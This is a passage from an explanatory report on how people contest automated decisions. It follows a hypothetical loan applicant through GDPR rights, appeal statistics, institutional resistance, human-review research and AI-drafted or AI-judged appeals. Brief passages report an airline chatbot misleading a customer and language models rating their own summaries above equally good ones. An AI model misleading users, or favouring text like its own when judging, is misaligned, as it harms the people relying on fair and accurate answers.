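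Diakopoulos goes further, arguing that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee arguments about their own decisions. That seems right for the final ruling, especially when the dispute is about what norm would be fair. A network of arguments could still help a human reviewer see which points the lender has not answered. But if a bureau added the network to an ordinary scoring model it already uses, the network would explain the review and not the original score.

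### What the reviewer needs

Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman (2025) argue that designers must give the staff who oversee AI systems the means to contest an output. As Diakopoulos reports, these staff need access to the normative reasons for the output and the authority to act on them. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman borrow the idea of a "defeater" from philosophy. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion, as Ana's payslip does by showing that the recorded income is false. A rebutting defeater, such as her long record of paying rent, is evidence that the conclusion itself is wrong.

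A loan officer who sees only "540: refuse" can't judge either kind of evidence properly. If the officer also knows that the cut-off exists because the lender wants at least an 80 per cent chance of repayment, the rent record is clearly relevant, since it bears on that chance. An officer who wrongly believes the law requires a score of 600 will think no evidence can help.

The officer needs enough authority to decide the case. If they can approve exceptions only up to €5,000, they can't resolve a dispute about an €8,000 loan and must be able to pass it to someone who can. A manager who criticises every departure from the score can remove the officer's authority without changing any written rule. The officer also needs enough time. Closing 40 cases in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to read a payslip but not to check a year of bank statements.

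The reviewer should also be someone who didn't make the original decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020) cites earlier research in which people considered an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. However, changing the reviewer doesn't guarantee a new assessment. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons and colleagues ask designers to consider whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. It would in Ana's case, unless someone corrected her income first.

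### What affected people say they need

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2025) studied what information and procedures people need to contest decisions that public bodies make about them using algorithms. People may object not only to a result but also to the system's goal, its data sources or automation itself. A form that offers only "my data are wrong" would exclude these broader objections. Diakopoulos also concludes from the study that people need a channel for real dialogue, and that groups such as unions can gather more information and keep up pressure for longer than an individual can.

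Kolarova and Schmude similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that people need to know a system's purpose as well as how it works. Ana can see how the bureau calculated her score if she knows how much weight the formula gives to income. To judge whether the lender's policy is reasonable, she also needs to know what the policy is meant to achieve.

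Many people will want help from someone who understands such systems. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to develop an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. A counsellor who handles many cases can learn the interface once and recognise recurring errors, while each client would have to start from scratch. Relying on counsellors may, however, put people without one at a greater disadvantage.

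Catarina Moreira and colleagues (2025) proposed a Contestability Assessment Scale to measure how well a system meets such needs. It has more than 20 criteria, covering technical design as well as legal and organisational procedures. A score could help a regulator compare lenders or show a lender where to improve.

Any such total can mislead, because a challenge is a series of steps and a failure at one can end it. Suppose an assessor averaged 20 criteria, and a lender met all of them except that its reviewers couldn't change decisions. The lender would score 95 per cent, yet no applicant could win. Small losses at each step also add up. If 90 per cent of people with a good case get through each of the six steps, only about 53 per cent reach the end (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). An assessor should therefore report the weakest step alongside the total.

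### A specification for Ana's lender

The lender could combine these ideas into a procedure for Ana's case. Some parts are required by law, at least where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and others are researchers' proposals.

| Step | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The lender keeps the €1,100 income and its origin, the score of 540, the cut-off of 600, the model version, and who had authority over the decision | *Record Sufficiency* (2026); the 2022 framework |
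| Send | It gives Ana the figure, its origin and its effect on the score, explains the purpose of the cut-off, and tells her how to object | Article 15 of the GDPR; the Dun & Bradstreet ruling; Kolarova and Schmude |
| Ask | It asks what she thinks is wrong, accepts documents, offers a conversation, and lets a counsellor act for her | Article 22(3) of the GDPR; Yurrita and colleagues; Schmude and colleagues |
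| Check | A new officer verifies her payslip, and the bureau reruns the same model with the correct income | Lyons and colleagues; Veluwenkamp and Buijsman; Freiesleben and colleagues |
| Change | The bureau corrects its file, and the lender makes a new decision and gives reasons | Article 16 of the GDPR; Lyons and colleagues |
| Follow up | The lender looks for other people affected by the same error and reports it to whoever can fix the cause | Alfrink and colleagues |

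The log comes first because nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, as *Record Sufficiency* points out. The paper also warns that checking a record for consistency doesn't show that it is true, so the lender would still need Ana's payslip.

Keeping detailed records of applicants also creates a privacy risk. The lender could limit the risk by restricting access to the log and deleting it once the time for objections and lawsuits has passed. *Contestable Black Boxes* suggests that recomputing a decision can still reveal some violations where full records aren't possible. For Ana, recomputing would work only if the bureau had kept the old model.

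The lender can't run the check alone, because the bureau owns the model. The lender's contract with the bureau should require it to keep old versions and to return a new score within, say, five working days. Suppose the corrected income raises Ana's score to 630. The officer confirms that the rest of her file is right and that her repayments would stay below 35 per cent of her income, then approves the loan. If the score had reached only 590, the officer would still have to consider her rent record before answering.

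Other objections need different checks. If Ana thought the 35 per cent limit was unfair, the loan officer could make an exception for her but couldn't change the policy, so her objection should also go to the managers who set the limit. If she complained that nobody had really read her application, the log should show who opened it and for how long.

Ana's correction may help other people too. If the telephone company reported her income from when she was a student, the mistake may affect only her. If it recorded some customers' fortnightly pay as monthly pay, hundreds of files could be wrong. The bureau should check the company's other entries without waiting for each person to object.

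The cost of reviewing objections depends mostly on how many people object. If a lender refuses 320 of 1,000 applicants and 5 per cent of them object, 16 reviews of 45 minutes each take 12 hours. If half object, they take 120 hours, or three weeks of one officer's time. The lender therefore saves money when the objection form is hard to find, and it may mistake a low number of objections for a sign of good decisions. To check, the lender could regularly pick 50 uncontested refusals and ask those applicants to confirm the main entries in their files. If four of the 50 files list the wrong income, the lender has a problem that the number of objections didn't reveal.

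## What happens when people contest

Few organisations handle objections as carefully as Ana's imaginary lender would. Researchers who study real and simulated appeals have measured two easily confused outcomes, whether people feel fairly treated and whether anyone reverses a wrong decision. Most experiments measure perceived fairness, because asking people how fair a procedure seems is much easier than finding out whether a decision was wrong.

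### Whether an appeal feels fair

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment about unfavourable moderation decisions on social media. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the automated decision was, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeals improved these ratings.

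What people wrote in their appeals may help explain this. Besides disputing the decision, they questioned the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post can't address most of these objections. According to *AppealMod* (2023), most platforms' appeal systems don't give users a space to explain themselves. The European Commission has since criticised platforms' appeal mechanisms in preliminary findings, summarised in RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

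*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a study of a loan refusal. The 267 participants read about Kim, an invented applicant whom a bank had turned down. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases where the software was unsure, whether and how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. In one kind of appeal, Kim could send new information to the original decision-maker. In the other, a different person would decide again from the same information.

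Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and the right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Human oversight of the original decision made no measurable difference to how fair the procedure seemed.

Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information, and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. The appeal mainly raised their agreement that the outcome could be corrected, which is nearly the same as agreeing that an appeal exists. This may explain some of the difference from Vaccaro's experiment, though people may also expect less of a social network than of a bank.

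In 2022 Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a quick review by a human in which they could take part, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Lyons, Miller and Velloso suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023) that people prefer human review partly because they want to improve their chances and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. People with weak cases could prefer it for the same reason. In the paper's online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

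All four studies measured perceptions or preferences, so none could show that an appeal corrects mistakes. In Kim's case, there was no fact about whether the bank had made a mistake.

A good procedure can make people accept a bad decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority gives them reasons they can understand and treats them neutrally and with respect. Abiri considers this acceptance a proper aim of regulation, alongside accuracy and safety. But Ana would benefit more from a curt email correcting her income than from a courteous hearing that left the wrong figure of €1,100 in her file.

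### How many people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on reversals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older and disabled Americans. These plans often require doctors to get approval before treating patients. Insurers may use AI to review these requests, but the published figures don't separate automated refusals from others.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

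For social media, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms and won 30 per cent of the appeals. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in the cases they closed.

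| Where people appealed | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Platforms' own appeals in the EU, first two years | Not published | 30% |
| Independent bodies in the EU, first half of 2025 | Not published | 52% |

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned more than three quarters of the content-moderation decisions it reviewed between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The centre complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently and did little to tell users about their rights. It still received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reports.

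### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In a class action filed in 2023, plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of using a faulty algorithm to cut short patients' care after they leave hospital. They put the algorithm's error rate at 90 per cent because patients win about nine in ten appeals, but they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. The low appeal rate undermines the 90 per cent estimate, because patients who appeal tend to have better evidence, more to lose or a more persistent doctor than others who were refused care.

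The Medicare Advantage figures show that a reversal rate doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong, or what share of patients with a good case appealed and won. Of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, about 115 led to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals succeeded. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent of the refusals could have been wrong. If 150 of the 1,000 were wrong, 62 per cent of the patients with a good case appealed and won, but if 700 were wrong, only 13 per cent did.

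A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. A failed appeal doesn't prove the refusal was right. Appeals also don't reveal mistaken approvals, because nobody appeals against them.

A low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. In traditional Medicare, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent. This may be because only people with strong cases appeal when appeals are rare. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest success rate, 51 per cent.

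Measuring the error rate requires examining refusals that nobody appealed, as well as those that were. The inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded that year, so treating the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

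Insurers reversed about 6 per cent of refusals on appeal, since 7.5 per cent were appealed and a little over 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That is less than half of the 13 per cent of refusals in the sample that were wrong. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that many patients with a good case never got their treatment approved.

### How institutions resist

Pi and colleagues studied disputes that became public. They collected 87 distinct cases from a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from further ones. Three researchers classified the final 43.

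Individuals usually contested after an AI system had already harmed them. Public-interest groups supported them or acted for larger populations, while unions and employees sometimes objected before any harm occurred. Regulators also brought challenges when they lacked the power to enforce their own decisions. Many disputes began over a single output and widened to the system's design, the use of AI for that purpose, or the institution's practices. Some people objected to the data centres that AI requires.

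The organisations seldom just reviewed the output and replied. Some denied responsibility. After its chatbot misled a customer about a fare, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Others denied the harm. When a user complained about the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, an executive there accused her of inventing the complaints, and the association acknowledged the problem only after the evidence was public.

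Organisations also disputed whether anyone could challenge them. The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut home care for disabled people, the state argued that recipients had to use its internal procedures before going to court. Courts rejected both arguments, but the challengers had to spend time and money answering them.

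Arkansas also defended its algorithm as more objective than human assessors. Detroit's police chief defended facial recognition by blaming "poor investigative work" after a false match led officers to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Such explanations can be true, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, but they draw attention away from the system.

The remaining tactics were secrecy and delay. UnitedHealth tried to limit what the patients suing it could learn about its algorithm. Idaho had not fully replaced its Medicaid formula by 2026, nine years after the court order. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes that would apply to everyone. An operator could treat Ana the same way by approving her loan and leaving the telephone company's other errors in place.

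Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over A-level grades. In each, the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. Even large and visible campaigns failed when their demands threatened an important contract or investment.

The study can't show how often institutions resist, because an organisation that quietly corrects a mistake rarely makes the news. An institution that defends itself isn't always being evasive, since some challengers are wrong. The study's evidence is most useful for anticipating what happens after an institution first refuses to cooperate.

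### Who can afford to contest

Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied people seeking land records in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They asked about the whole process, from application to appeal. *Contestability on the Margins*, published in 2024, reports that people needed an explanation when they were refused, but often could not act on it. Some were afraid to contest, and others had no access to legal knowledge. In the United States, race and immigration status affected people's position, as caste and rural isolation did in India.

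People often relied on lawyers or charity staff to pursue a case. Human review alone was not enough, because these applicants had little influence over officials either. Ana can send a payslip to a stranger at the lender with little risk, but it is harder for a tenant to complain if they fear drawing attention to a relative's immigration status.

*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts, and finds that transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers to recovering them. *Contestability for content moderation* (2021) reports on workshops where people from communities that had experienced problems with moderation designed their own procedures. They asked for representation, better communication and compassion.

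These findings support an objection to relying on individual rights, which is that they leave the affected person to find the operator's error. The people with the least time, money and confidence to do this are often those whom errors hurt most. Suppose a faulty record format causes 1,000 borrowers to be refused loans, and each would need ten hours to contest the refusal. Together they would spend 10,000 hours on a fault that one engineer might fix in a week. If only the 100 most confident borrowers object, the operator corrects their files and the other 900 files stay wrong.

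People who bring a challenge together can divide this work. They can compare refusals and find a pattern, pay one expert instead of many, and continue if one of them drops out. An association supported the drivers who complained about Uber. Diakopoulos quotes Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues, who found that people often depend on coalitions to work out what information they need and how to get it.

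Article 80 of the EU's GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states can let organisations act without being asked. Someone like Ana also has one advantage over a customer, because she never accepted the company's terms of service and is generally not bound by them. Pi and colleagues note that companies often use these terms to choose the court or the law for disputes.

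Collective challenges have drawbacks too. People affected by the same system may want different things. A borrower may need a loan this month, while a campaign group may prefer a long lawsuit that sets a precedent. A group can also win a general change that does nothing for its members. Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chatbots before any of the families suing it had obtained a remedy.

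Individual rights are still necessary for cases like Ana's, where the error may affect only one person. Collective cases also depend on these rights for evidence, because someone has to request files before anyone can compare them. The objection is strongest against a regulator that treats these rights as a reason not to inspect systems itself.

### Whether human review works

Most legal remedies for automated decisions depend on a person reviewing the decision. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have good reason to doubt it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestions were correct, but only about 20 per cent of the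 time when the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

Officials may also defer to software for reasons that have little to do with trust. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that staff were short of time and feared having to justify changes to their supervisors.

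Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that requiring oversight can therefore make a flawed system seem safe enough to use, and that it gives vendors and agencies someone else to blame when the system fails. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review both.

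Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to an algorithm's output. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family and could see that the score didn't fit. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people did not defer to algorithmic advice more than to the same advice from a human expert.

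Most of this research is about people who work with an output from the start. A reviewer on appeal has a different task, because someone has told them what is wrong and often sent proof. Medicare Advantage insurers change most of the decisions that patients appeal, which shows that reviewers don't always defer to the first decision, whether a person or an AI made it. A loan officer who fails to question a suspicious score may well still notice that Ana's payslip contradicts it.

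Green's argument therefore seems strongest against routine oversight, where a person watches hundreds of outputs and nobody objects. It seems weaker against the review of a specific complaint, if the reviewer has the time and authority to act. But an operator that relies on appeals to catch its mistakes will miss most of them if only one in nine people who are refused files an appeal.

### AI that drafts and judges appeals

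Language models could lead more people to appeal by making appeals easier to write. Patients can already use AI tools to contest insurers' refusals. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints about financial companies to the US regulator CFPB. Complaints that a detection program classified as AI-written were more likely to win some relief from the company. In separate experiments, readers were more inclined to compensate people when a language model had improved the wording of their complaints.

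Drafting tools help people who write badly or in a second language, but they don't make complaints more accurate. They can also introduce made-up facts or rules, and the person who signs the letter is responsible for them.

Making appeals easier would also increase their number. If people appealed half of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals, insurers would receive about two million appeals instead of roughly 470,000, and would be under strong pressure to automate their replies.

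Software can reduce the work of reviewing appeals without deciding any of them. *AppealMod* tested a program that asks banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator reads their appeal. In a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users, most people didn't finish the extra step. Moderators saw 30 per cent of the appeals but granted about as many as they did without the program. Most of the people who gave up on that forum seem to have had weak cases. A benefits office couldn't assume the same, since its claimants may give up because they are ill or can't follow the form.

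Evidence on AI as a judge is still limited. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The model's rulings followed precedent and were hardly affected by sympathy, roughly the opposite of the judges' rulings. Newer models may behave differently.

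People might see either pattern as a fault. Some of Yurrita's participants liked a process that treats everyone the same, and others wanted a human who would consider personal circumstances. A model that applies the rules consistently might help an applicant from a district that a loan officer dislikes, but it might be less helpful to someone whose unusual case the rules don't cover.

A model may also favour text like its own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. If models showed the same preference when judging appeals, applicants could gain an advantage by writing theirs with the operator's model.

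A current model can compare a payslip with a credit file, and would probably do so more reliably than a tired loan officer. Diakopoulos's objection that AI systems can't referee such disputes is therefore too broad for simple factual questions. The objection that they shouldn't referee them is harder to answer. If Ana argues that the lender's cut-off is unfair, somebody has to take responsibility for keeping or changing it, and a model that the lender chose, instructed and can replace is not an independent judge of the lender's policy.

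The DSA and Article 22 of the GDPR already require human involvement in some reviews. A possible compromise is to let software grant an appeal but never reject one. Ana's lender could then approve her loan automatically once a verified payslip raised her score above the cut-off. Its loan officers would have more time for the appeals the software couldn't grant.
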